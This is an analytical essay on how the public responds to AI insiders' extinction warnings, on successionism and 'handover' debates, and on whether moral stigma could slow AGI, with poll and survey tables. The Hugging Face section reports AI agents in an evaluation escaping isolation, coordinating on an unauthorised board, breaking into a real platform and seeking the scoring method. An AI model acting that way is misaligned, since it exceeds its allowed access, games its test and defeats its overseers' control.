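Giving up money mostly shows that a person is sincere, and Hamiel objects that sincere insiders may be mistaken. Amrith Ramkumar of the *Wall Street Journal* said in an interview carried by the public television station TPT that Coxon had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. A company with that reputation will attract people who are already worried about AI, and many of them would be worried even if the danger were small. So a reader could be certain that Coxon was sincere and still put the ratio near 1.2.

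Agreement among colleagues is similarly hard to weigh. If Coxon and Hubinger had reached their views independently, and each warning had a ratio of three, the listener would multiply her odds of 0.25 by three twice and end at a probability of 69%. But they worked for the same company and had presumably heard many of the same arguments. If Hubinger's warning has a ratio of only 1.2 after Coxon's is counted, she ends at 47%. A listener who had known for years what AI executives said about extinction should have changed her estimate less than in either case, because she had already counted most of the evidence.

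### "If they believed it, they would quit"

Zeteo asked what had taken the researchers so long, and mocked several of them for still working at the companies they were warning about. Readers could naturally go on to doubt that the researchers believe what they say, because hardly anyone would keep a job at a factory that they thought had a one-in-ten chance of killing their children.

Resigning is stronger evidence that an employee believes in the danger than staying is evidence that they don't. For example, a company might have 100 employees who believe in the danger and 100 who don't. If 20 of the believers resign over some period, and five of the others leave for ordinary reasons, then 80% of the 25 who left were believers, compared with 46% of the 175 who stayed. Someone who was initially 50% confident that a particular employee believed in the danger should therefore become much more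 confident if that employee resigns, but only slightly less confident if they stay. Staying would be the stronger evidence only if nearly all believers quit, and there are several reasons why they might not.

The best-known argument for staying comes from Coxon himself. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think nobody else will act responsibly. If a less careful company would otherwise win, resigning could make the outcome worse. But every company can make this argument about every other, and it justifies staying at any level of risk. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead.

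The argument is also stronger for some jobs than for others. When an alignment researcher leaves, the company has one fewer person working on safety, whereas a pretraining researcher's departure leaves one fewer making models more capable. Hubinger and Coxon could have agreed exactly on the odds of extinction and still have been right, each in his own judgment, to make opposite choices.

Some researchers may also believe in the danger and keep working on AI anyway, for the salary, the interest of the work or the benefits they expect if all goes well. Similarly, smokers don't usually deny that smoking kills. The researchers' conduct would then reflect both their values and their estimates, and an outsider couldn't infer either from it without knowing the other.

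Marks's remark that senior staff were more worried counts against the idea that real fear drives people out, since they have had the longest to leave. This is one insider's impression, however, and senior people presumably have the most money at stake. Zeteo raised the issue of money with Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who had talked about burning his equity to the ground, and asked whether he and his colleagues would do it once the IPO brought in billions.

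Amodei's critics can make the same inference about a whole company. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before. That doesn't prove Amodei was insincere in September, for much the same reasons that a researcher's decision to stay doesn't prove insincerity. But hearing Anthropic's chief executive say "we need to slow down" did little to help readers predict how fast the company would go.

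### Polls after the resignation

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of American adults released on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. In a YouGov poll in the spring, only 45% said they were concerned about AI ending the human race.

It would be a mistake to put the 28-point difference down to Coxon. Quinnipiac asked about a potential threat to survival, and YouGov about AI causing the end of the human race, which is a good deal more definite. Quinnipiac gives no earlier result for its own survival question. Only questions that a pollster has asked more than once, in the same words, can show a change:

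| Repeated question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| YouGov: liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) |
| YouGov: conservatives concerned about the same | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) |

Quinnipiac's figure moved only slightly, towards optimism. The larger change, a rise of 11 points, came in the year before March, while Coxon was still at OpenAI. This is fair evidence that the September warnings did not turn people against AI in general, but weak evidence about extinction, which was not part of the question.

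YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* covers the right subject, but its two readings are three years apart, so they can't show when liberals changed their minds. Concern among all Americans was about the same in spring 2026 as in 2023. But if liberals make up about a quarter of adults, a 19-point rise among them should have added almost five points to the national figure. Either many liberals became worried only after the spring, in which case the summer's events may have contributed, or moderates had become less worried in the meantime.

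Whenever the shift happened, a belief that was once about equally common among liberals and conservatives is now more common among liberals. That could make the belief more useful to Democratic candidates, but it could also make laws based on it harder to pass. Cruz's reaction was an exception to this partisan pattern.

Quinnipiac's other new questions measured opinion in late September, but there are no earlier results to compare them with. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Coxon and Hubinger had warned mainly about AI that people can't control, but after three weeks of publicity this was the less common worry. Quinnipiac also offered four options for what US companies should do about the pace of development. Of those asked, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing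 powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Together, 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, though most of them chose slowing down.

Of Americans polled, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. Only 3% had a lot. Amodei had complained in August of "a crisis of trust", in which ordinary people always suspect the industry of being up to something. Distrust could make a warning either less alarming or more so. Some listeners will assume that an executive who talks about extinction is advertising, and ignore him. Others will think that if even AI executives admit the danger, things must be bad. Quinnipiac could have distinguished these reactions by comparing concern about survival between people who trust AI leaders and people who don't, and by asking those who don't what they made of the warnings.

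### The break-in at Hugging Face

Even if fear had clearly risen between March and September, the rise could have had other causes, chiefly an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large number of AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined in breaking into Hugging Face (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

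About a week after OpenAI announced the break-out, Anthropic announced that its own models had also got into real computer systems during tests. Huamani reports that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. Anthropic later explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. The models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real.

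None of this came close to killing anyone. But it offered a better reason to change one's mind than a resignation does, because investigators could examine what the agents did, which nobody can do with a researcher's p(doom). Engagious' focus groups had also responded better to it than to famous names.

The break-in also influenced much of what people said in September. Coxon told Axios that the summer's cyber incidents had made the danger clear. Amodei's essay opened with them and with self-improving AI. The July letter followed reports that OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment, and Quinnipiac introduced its results by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". It may therefore be a little artificial to separate the public fear that came from Coxon from the fear that came from Hugging Face, because many people will have first heard about Hugging Face while reading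 about Coxon.

A pollster could still have roughly separated the effects of the two events by putting YouGov's extinction question to new samples in June, August and late September. The results would have shown whether concern rose after the break-in, after the resignation, or after both. Quinnipiac polled in March and September, before and after both events, so a change between its polls could reflect either event or the summer's arguments over data centres.

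### November

The September polls came too soon to show whether any effect on the public lasted. AI did not become a leading issue in the midterm elections two months later, but voters could have still been more afraid of AI than they were in August and voted based on prices anyway.

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

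In September, Hubinger had called the risk from the models of the time low and said his fear was about superintelligence, whereas these employees were worried about systems that already existed. A model can be unsafe to release without being able to end humanity, and "many" unnamed employees could be a tenth of the staff or most of it. Unlike a ten-year estimate of extinction, though, their fear concerns a decision the companies have to make soon and outsiders will be able to see. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

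## Whether exposing researchers' values raises or lowers concern

Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10%, a forecast he clearly hoped was wrong. A few people in AI make similar forecasts but say they wouldn't mind that outcome. Some campaigners want the public to hear much more about those people. If voters learned that part of the field would accept human extinction, they might become far more alarmed about AI, or they might decide the subject was too odd to take seriously.

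### Expecting AI to take over and wanting it to

Expecting AI to take over from humanity is different from wanting it to. Critics often confuse the two, partly because people in AI tend to say what they think is inevitable without saying whether they like it. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes an unspoken agreement in the industry that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies. He said people agree on this because they think it is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good, and he urged his audience to reject the consensus. But in Axios's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), he also said that some people do think it is good.

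A survey of AI researchers shows the same gap. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 51% thought AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, but only 29% wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible. So at least 22% thought the research would lead to AGI but did not want to develop AI that quickly.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) argues that technology "prophets" promote a story in which godlike AI is bound to arrive and only they can keep humanity safe from it. People who stand to gain from a future have a reason to call it inevitable, because hardly anyone is blamed for what would have happened anyway.

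### Successionism in its holders' own words

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, an essay by the philosopher Émile Torres, quotes a 1989 article in which Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century" and then offers ways to speed up the process. Moravec thought of the machines that would replace us as the children of our minds.

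Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, also compares AIs with children. He has written that they may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes an interview in which he asked whether a parent would want a button for switching off a child who did the wrong thing. The interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, and Sutton replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". (Few parents would be at peace with children who planned to kill them, so the comparison helps him less than it might seem to.)

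The usual argument has four steps:

1. Conscious experience is valuable wherever it occurs, and the human species has no special value apart from it.
2. AI could have such experience, and could have more of it, or better, than people do.
3. Preferring humans would then be a prejudice. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" on these grounds in 2015.
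4. People should therefore let AI inherit the world, even if humanity ends.

Nobody knows whether the second step is true. If the machines felt nothing, they would be worthless by the successionists' own standard, however many there were. The fourth step doesn't follow from the others. A mother can admit that the child next door is cleverer and happier than hers without concluding that hers should be replaced. To get from "AI minds would be valuable" to "people may die for them", a successionist must also claim that new lives can make up for the loss of existing ones, which many moral philosophers reject.

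People who hold this view differ in how far they take it. Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who runs symposia on the subject, wants a "worthy successor". According to an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he defines this as an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would gladly let it "determine the future path of life itself". The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued that people should deliberately bring about their own extinction if they can create artificial creatures with better lives. Effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to develop AI as fast as possible, is divided. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, has written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", while Garry Tan, a prominent supporter, says that the movement doesn't mean replacing humans with robots.

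### How many researchers hold the view

No survey has measured successionism among AI researchers, so any percentage is a guess. One commenter in an online argument estimated that 5% to 10% of people in AI development hold the view. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes the idea as gradually gaining momentum, but that is a judgement about trends in published argument, not a count of believers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked researchers whether developers should build AI that has experiences of its own. That is a related but different question, since a person can want to treat conscious machines well without wanting them to replace humans.

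Reporters who have met successionists disagree about how much they matter. Vox says that the view is not fringe and that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended Faggella's symposium in New York in September 2025. One researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that, on a cosmic level, he was okay with humans not surviving. But Faggella told a dissenting speaker that they were probably in the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him, which suggests that successionism is uncommon. In Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier says that few people hold the belief but that they occupy "stations of great influence".

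In *Handing over humanity*, an account of her first three weeks in San Francisco, the writer Teslo (2026) also calls successionism uncommon. She found much more widespread the idea of "handover" or "handoverism", in which humanity survives but lets AI direct its future. Her evidence is also anecdotal and limited by her short stay, but the distinction is useful because someone may support handover in order to keep people alive. One AI developer told her that handover was not his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying.

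The largest survey of AI researchers' worries gives some idea of what ordinary researchers are like. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take part in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They compared some of the answers with a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public.

| | AI researchers | British public |
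|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks | 87% | 57% |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |

Researchers were much more hopeful than the public, but both groups named disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime as the top three harms. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later, though the British researchers didn't differ markedly from the rest.

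O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of researchers named existential risk, and another 4% named aligning or controlling AI. About 11% named malicious use. The team's summary, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because a researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction may well worry more about disinformation because it is already happening.

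The 97% of respondents who named a worry other than extinction gave answers about fraud, lost jobs and biased decisions, harms that matter only to someone who cares what happens to people. Those answers suggest they aren't successionists, although in principle any number of them could be, since a successionist presumably wouldn't have named extinction either. Only about 4% of those invited were included in the analysis, and 77% worked in universities or research organisations, so the survey can't show what the staff of a few leading AI companies think. Some evidence of their views comes from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter asking for tools to slow AI development, which 1,386 employees have signed. It warns of systems "beyond our ability to understand or control", which people who hope AI will take control would be unlikely to fear.

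### The case that exposure fuels concern

Geoffrey Miller believes that a significant minority of AI researchers would consider human extinction a good thing, as long as AI flourished afterwards. He has written that the general public "urgently needs to understand this pro-extinction mind-set", because ordinary people want their children and their culture to continue. He expects that the more people learn about it, the more likely a moral backlash becomes. A forum commenter also predicted that publicising AGI researchers' motives would make a backlash more likely.

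Research on trust gives a reason to think they might be right. In the 1990s, Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich argued that when people can't assess a risk themselves, they consider whether those managing it share their values. For example, a passenger who can't inspect an aircraft's engines can still judge whether the airline cares about her safety. In 2000, Michael Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Claudia Roth tested this idea by asking people about nuclear power, pesticides and artificial sweeteners. Respondents who thought the people managing these risks shared their values trusted them more, and those with more trust saw smaller risks and larger benefits. Siegrist and Cvetkovich also found that trust and perceived risk were closely related for hazards people knew little about, but not for hazards they knew well.

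Hardly anyone can judge the risk of extinction from AI directly, so trust should matter a great deal. A developer who doesn't mind if humanity ends may take fewer precautions, so learning this about him is a sensible reason to think the danger is greater. But the studies were correlational. People may decide that nuclear power's managers have bad values because they already fear nuclear power, rather than fear it because of the managers' values.

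Musk provided a small natural test on 5 October 2026, when he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the short program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. Many readers took him to mean that humanity's job was to start AI and then step aside. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, records 5.61 million views and a reply from the AI critic Gary Marcus, who called the post terrifying. Miller responded in a similar tone. Both men were already alarmed, so their replies can't show how the post affected anyone else. The post also got about 20,000 likes.

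### What lay people think of human extinction

Exposing successionists would do little to alarm people who didn't object to extinction. In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber published surveys of 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Respondents thought humanity should prevent its own extinction, but most did not consider extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone and left survivors to rebuild. They seemed to focus on the deaths, which are almost as numerous in the second case, rather than on the later generations who would never exist.

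More people found extinction uniquely bad when the scenario involved less direct harm, when the researchers told them to consider the long-term consequences, or when extinction meant missing out on a wonderful future.

That last result could help a successionist as well as Miller. If people judge extinction partly by the quality of the future it prevents, a successionist might try to persuade them that a wonderful future without humans would be just as good. The surveys didn't test that argument, but they do suggest that campaigners would get a stronger reaction by saying a researcher doesn't mind if your children die than by saying he doesn't mind if the species ends.

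Americans have since rejected some much milder futures. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 American adults. The poll covered outcomes in which nobody dies and which AI companies might describe as success. It found that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% viewed an AI-run future negatively and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Another 72% opposed legal rights for AI, which conflicts with a philosophy that treats preferring humans as a prejudice. If most people don't want benevolent machines in charge, they are unlikely to welcome machines that replace them.

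### The case that exposure undermines concern

Successionism is so far from what most people believe that many may assume it is a joke, or that a critic has quoted someone out of context. Readers also have to take the most startling remarks on trust, because Vox could attend the New York symposium only by agreeing not to name anyone except the keynote speakers. Someone who decides the quotations are nonsense may also dismiss the risk of extinction, even though that risk doesn't depend on anyone wanting it.

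Publicity can also expose the values of the people who warn about extinction. Many of them have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and time to do the most good, or to longtermism, the view that shaping the far future is a leading moral priority. In the Truthdig essay, Torres complains that longtermists use "humanity" to include posthuman descendants, such as people who have become software. On that definition, *Homo sapiens* could die out without humanity going extinct. Torres quotes the longtermist philosopher Toby Ord, who warns that "forever preserving humanity as it now is" might waste most of our potential.

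Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the term "successionism" makes other people seem less objectionable than they are, because many who reject successionism still want humans to turn themselves into something else. Torres mentions Sam Altman, who talks of merging with machines, and Dario Amodei, who has written about uploading minds. Some people who want posthumans also want ordinary humans to live alongside them, but Torres thinks this would never last because posthumans would have no reason to keep us.

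That forecast may be right, but it doesn't show that Ord or Amodei wants ordinary humans to disappear. Torres's point about definitions is harder to answer. A campaigner who asks the public to help prevent "human extinction" but privately uses the phrase in an unusual sense will lose trust when people find out, for the reason Earle and Cvetkovich gave.

Funding has already drawn press attention. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covers the 2023 survey of AI researchers that produced the median estimate of 5%, but much of the article is about the survey's authors. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, was partly funded by organisations that support effective altruism. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had declined to take part because he thought many questions came from a "doomer" perspective.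 Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, regretted taking part and called the extinction scenarios vague. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies effective altruists' campaigns, said that a backlash against effective altruism was coming.

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, replied that at least one survey should ask whether researchers consider existential risk a concern. She pointed out that she had written a long piece on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and said that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people thought. On the charge of being an effective altruist, she said, "I guess I could probably denounce EA or something." She had a point, since nothing she said about her own views would have changed the survey's accuracy. The funding gives readers a reason to look closely at the questions, but Dietterich's criticism of them doesn't depend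 on who paid for the survey.

Campaigners also face the danger that the public may mistake a small minority for the whole field. One participant in Miller's discussion pointed out that an "AI researcher" might be proving an obscure theorem and have no connection with AGI. How worried people should become depends heavily on the size of the minority. Suppose a listener puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if developers want humanity to survive and 20% if they don't care, and assumes that 5% of them don't care. Her overall estimate is 10.5%. If she learns that the true share is 10%, her estimate rises to only 11%, but if she concludes from the quotations that half the field doesn't care, it rises to 15%. (This treats all developers as equally influential, which Lanier would dispute.) Most of the increase to 15% would come from overestimating the minority, and AI companies could respond by pointing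 to the 1,386 employees who signed the July letter.

Van Erven also told Scientific American that talk of extinction was a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that it distracted readers from such problems, but a news editor with limited space still has to choose between covering a symposium on human extinction and covering a faulty benefits system.

### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

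Researchers' values became national news on 25 November 2026, when Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report also listed earlier remarks by Amodei. In February, he had said of life-or-death decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

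Rival executives had already taken the opposite side in public without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to "have the agency over the future".

Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He opposed letting AI govern but thought it clearly desirable in many cases to let it drive a car or design a cancer drug, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). He accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control while doing nothing different in their products. *Amodei says he does not want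 to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with him.

The distinction between governing and doing a task accounts for most of the old remarks, since taking a driverless taxi doesn't mean giving up self-determination. It works less well for the essay, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But Amodei had offered an economy in which AI makes those decisions as one possibility, and said its values might come from humans. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his previous remarks. Axios also exaggerated by using the term "free will", since its sources had described handing over some decision-making power.

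Other writers were not satisfied. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. He also cites a guess by one observer, Teslo, that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies know that people don't want a handover but have no better plan for superintelligence, other than not building it. If so, the executives may have been arguing over terminology, with none of them knowing how to avoid a handover.

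Both sides behaved as if exposure would hurt the industry. Mills reports that some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of turning over decisions because they feared it would feed a public backlash. That same week Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, raised a moral objection that a better safety record would not address. He cited Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

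The Blue Rose poll shows that handover is unpopular, but no poll has shown whether the dispute changed anyone's mind.

### Which side has the better evidence

The evidence modestly favours the view that exposing researchers' values raises concern, if "concern" means distrust and disapproval of the people building AI. Most Americans reject even the friendlier futures that some developers hope for. Research on other technologies links a clash of values to distrust and a greater sense of risk, and AI leaders with a lot to lose expect the publicity to hurt them. The evidence for the opposing view is mostly what researchers and commentators say about one another, and none of them has shown that people worry less about AI after learning about effective altruism.

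There is much less reason to think exposing researchers' values makes people expect extinction. Americans already distrusted AI executives in September, and conservatives in the Engagious focus groups found warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei unconvincing. More distrust could make such warnings even less convincing.

A randomised experiment could settle most of this. Everyone except a control group would read the same warning, in which an AI researcher puts the chance of extinction at 10%. The researchers running the study would vary only what readers learn about him:

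| Effect to measure | One group reads that he | The comparison group reads that he |
|---|---|---|
| His values | would accept extinction if better minds took over | would consider extinction a tragedy |
| How rare those values are | would accept extinction, though nearly all his colleagues disagree | would accept extinction, with no mention of colleagues |
| His philosophy and funding | would consider extinction a tragedy, is a longtermist, and works for an institute that effective altruists fund | would consider extinction a tragedy, with no mention of philosophy or funding |

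This requires four versions of the text and a control group. The survey would need about 1,570 people in each group, or roughly 7,850 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. A survey of that size is large but affordable.

Support for slowing AI would be a poor main measure because it is already high. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. It would be better to ask readers separately how likely they think extinction is, whether they trust AI developers, and whether they think it is wrong to work on AGI. Readers should also say whether they believed the researcher meant what he said, since the objection about strangeness depends on that. They could also choose how much of their payment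 to give to a campaign against AGI, and answer the same questions again a month later.

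## The argument that moral condemnation would slow AGI

In May 2023 Geoffrey Miller entered an essay contest that asked how likely it was that someone would develop AGI by 1 January 2043. He thought forecasters concentrated on how hard AGI would be to build, and took it for granted that money and talented people would keep arriving. He expected a moral backlash to cut off both. His argument runs roughly as follows:

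1. Novels and films have made people wary of artificial minds since *Frankenstein*, so campaigners don't have to create the fear from nothing.
2. Within 20 years, narrow AI (AI that does particular tasks) will outrage people by taking their jobs, by serving sexual uses they find repulsive and by helping criminals and terrorists commit violence.
3. People tend to treat harmful things as evil, so the outrage will turn into moral stigma against AI research and the people who do it.
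4. Stigma spreads by association, from researchers to their employers and then to investors and suppliers.
5. AGI development depends on talent, funding, suppliers and legal permission, and stigma can restrict all four.
6. AGI is therefore less likely by 2043 than the technical difficulty alone would suggest.

Miller expected unemployment to matter most among professionals such as lawyers, accountants and journalists, who would have the education and free time to organise. He thought this part of the backlash would take 5 to 20 years. Fear of extinction was only one of many things he thought might contribute to the backlash.

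Miller had an extreme stigma in mind. Parents would disown children who worked in AI, and landlords would refuse to rent to them. Investors would sell shares in a company as large as Google because of one stigmatized AI unit. Lawyers, banks and caterers would turn AI companies away, and prosecutors would use existing laws against reckless endangerment. If all this happened, AGI would obviously take longer. Miller doesn't say how much longer, or what effect a milder stigma would have, in which researchers face some disapproval but keep working.

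He predicted a non-violent movement, because activists lose their moral advantage when they use violence, and he took no position in the essay on whether a backlash would be good. Soon afterwards, in replies to readers, he said he would probably end up recommending one as a way to reduce extinction risk. He later urged people who worry about AI to denounce its developers as evil. His later claims about how well stigma works therefore come from someone who was campaigning for a backlash as well as predicting one.

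### An earlier argument about accidents

In 2022, the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20% and offered $1.5 million to anyone who could persuade it to lower that estimate below 3%. In his entry, Trevor Klee accused forecasters of ignoring society's reaction to AI and proposed an estimate of 2%. He also admitted that he didn't understand how anyone could put an exact number on such a thing, so he probably based the figure more on the prize rules than on a calculation.

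Klee expected AI that was capable but still well short of AGI to cause a widely publicised accident. In one of his examples, an AI security system keeps a school locked during a shooting because the threat isn't over, trapping children inside. Parents then demand that people be able to override every AI system, and politicians agree. He based this pattern on what happened to nuclear power after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

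In Klee's version, frightened voters and cautious regulators are enough to slow AI development, even if nobody thinks AI researchers are wicked. If he is right, a slowdown after an accident would not show that Miller was right.

### Disliking something and condemning it

Moralisation turns a practical objection into a judgement of right and wrong. Someone who gives up meat to lower his cholesterol doesn't usually mind if his friend orders a steak. If he comes to believe that killing animals is wrong, he starts to mind the steak and may think less of his friend.

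Psychologists call a value "protected" when a person refuses to trade it for anything else, especially money. For example, many people think it is wrong to sell a kidney, even if a legal market would save lives. They would prohibit the practice whatever good or harm it did. This matters to Miller's argument because AI companies have a lot to offer, including cures and cheap services, and someone with a protected value against AI would turn it all down.

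Scott et al. (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, measured this kind of opposition in a survey of Americans from 2013. They asked participants to agree or disagree with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals:

- whether they had no objection to it
- whether it should be illegal "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks from allowing it"
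- whether doing a little of it was as wrong as doing twice as much
- whether it would be wrong even in a country where everybody accepted it

The classification rested mainly on the first two. Of 803 people who gave consistent answers, 515 (64%) opposed genetic modification, and 366 (71% of opponents and 46% of the whole group) would ban it whatever the benefits and risks. These absolute opponents also felt more disgust when they imagined someone eating modified food, averaging 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 4.4 among other opponents and 2.6 among supporters.

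The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, by Inbar, Scott and Rozin, surveyed 1,599 people in three countries and found that 93% of opponents in France and 87% in Germany were insensitive to consequences.

It is less clear that people mean it when they say they would oppose something whatever its benefits. In *No Absolutism Here* (2016), Gray and Schein reanalysed the American data and argued that perceived harm explained the moral judgements far better than disgust did. They called the absolutism hypothetical. The original researchers rejected the criticism, but there is reason to be cautious, because a person who thinks modified food is poisonous may find it hard to imagine that its risks are minor, and so may answer as if they were serious. In Scott et al.'s survey, 72% of people also wanted to ban fishing methods that kill dolphins,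 whatever the benefits, but they didn't have to give anything up to say so.

This measure is poorly suited to fear of extinction. Someone who condemns AGI development because it might kill everyone is objecting to a consequence and ought to drop the objection if AGI turned out to be safe, so the measure would count that person as a non-absolute opponent. But people can strongly condemn something because of its consequences. Hardly anyone would object to drunk driving if it never hurt anybody, yet drunk drivers face prison and disgrace. Miller's backlash could therefore consist largely of people who don't hold a protected value against AI.

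### Moral opposition to AI

The most direct evidence on AI comes from *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin-Madison survey of 2,519 American adults conducted in October 2025 and published the following June.

| Statement | Disagree | Neither | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating AI is wrong, regardless of its potential benefits | 49.5% | 24.0% | 26.5% |
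| Humanity should not have the power to create AI | 46.2% | 24.9% | 28.9% |
| Creating AI is a matter of right and wrong | 39.0% | 36.8% | 24.2% |
| Humanity has a moral obligation to take advantage of AI | 43.8% | 29.6% | 26.7% |
| Given its potential benefits, not creating AI would be irresponsible | 33.8% | 30.6% | 35.6% |

About a quarter of Americans said creating AI was wrong regardless of its benefits, though only 7% agreed strongly. About as many thought humanity was morally obliged to use it. A quarter of the population would be more than enough for a protest movement, but Miller's argument depends on people such as landlords and caterers turning AI researchers away, and most people in those jobs apparently don't think the researchers are doing anything wrong.

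The answers are also a little inconsistent. Slightly more people called creating AI wrong than called it a matter of right and wrong, though the first seems to imply the second. In the same survey, 59% agreed that AI would cross boundaries that should never be crossed. Taken literally, that is a severe moral judgement, but many of those people evidently didn't condemn the creation of AI. Perhaps they expected only some uses to be wrong.

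The survey could understate opposition to AGI for two reasons. It took place before the break-in at Hugging Face and the public resignation of September 2026. Eom and colleagues also described AI to respondents with examples such as self-driving cars and apps that recommend music. Someone who has no objection to creating a music app could easily think it wicked to create a superintelligence. No survey seems to have included the "regardless of the benefits" question about AGI itself.

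*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* applies measures like those from the food research to particular uses of AI. Opposition ranged from 6% to 44% of Americans, depending on the use. Most opponents said that benefits wouldn't change their minds, that the amount didn't matter and that the use would be wrong everywhere. An earlier version reports such a majority among opponents of AI art, AI companions and legal AI, three of the four uses it covered. Inzlicht, a psychologist who worked on the research, stresses that the people who moralise AI are "a minority despite how loud they are".

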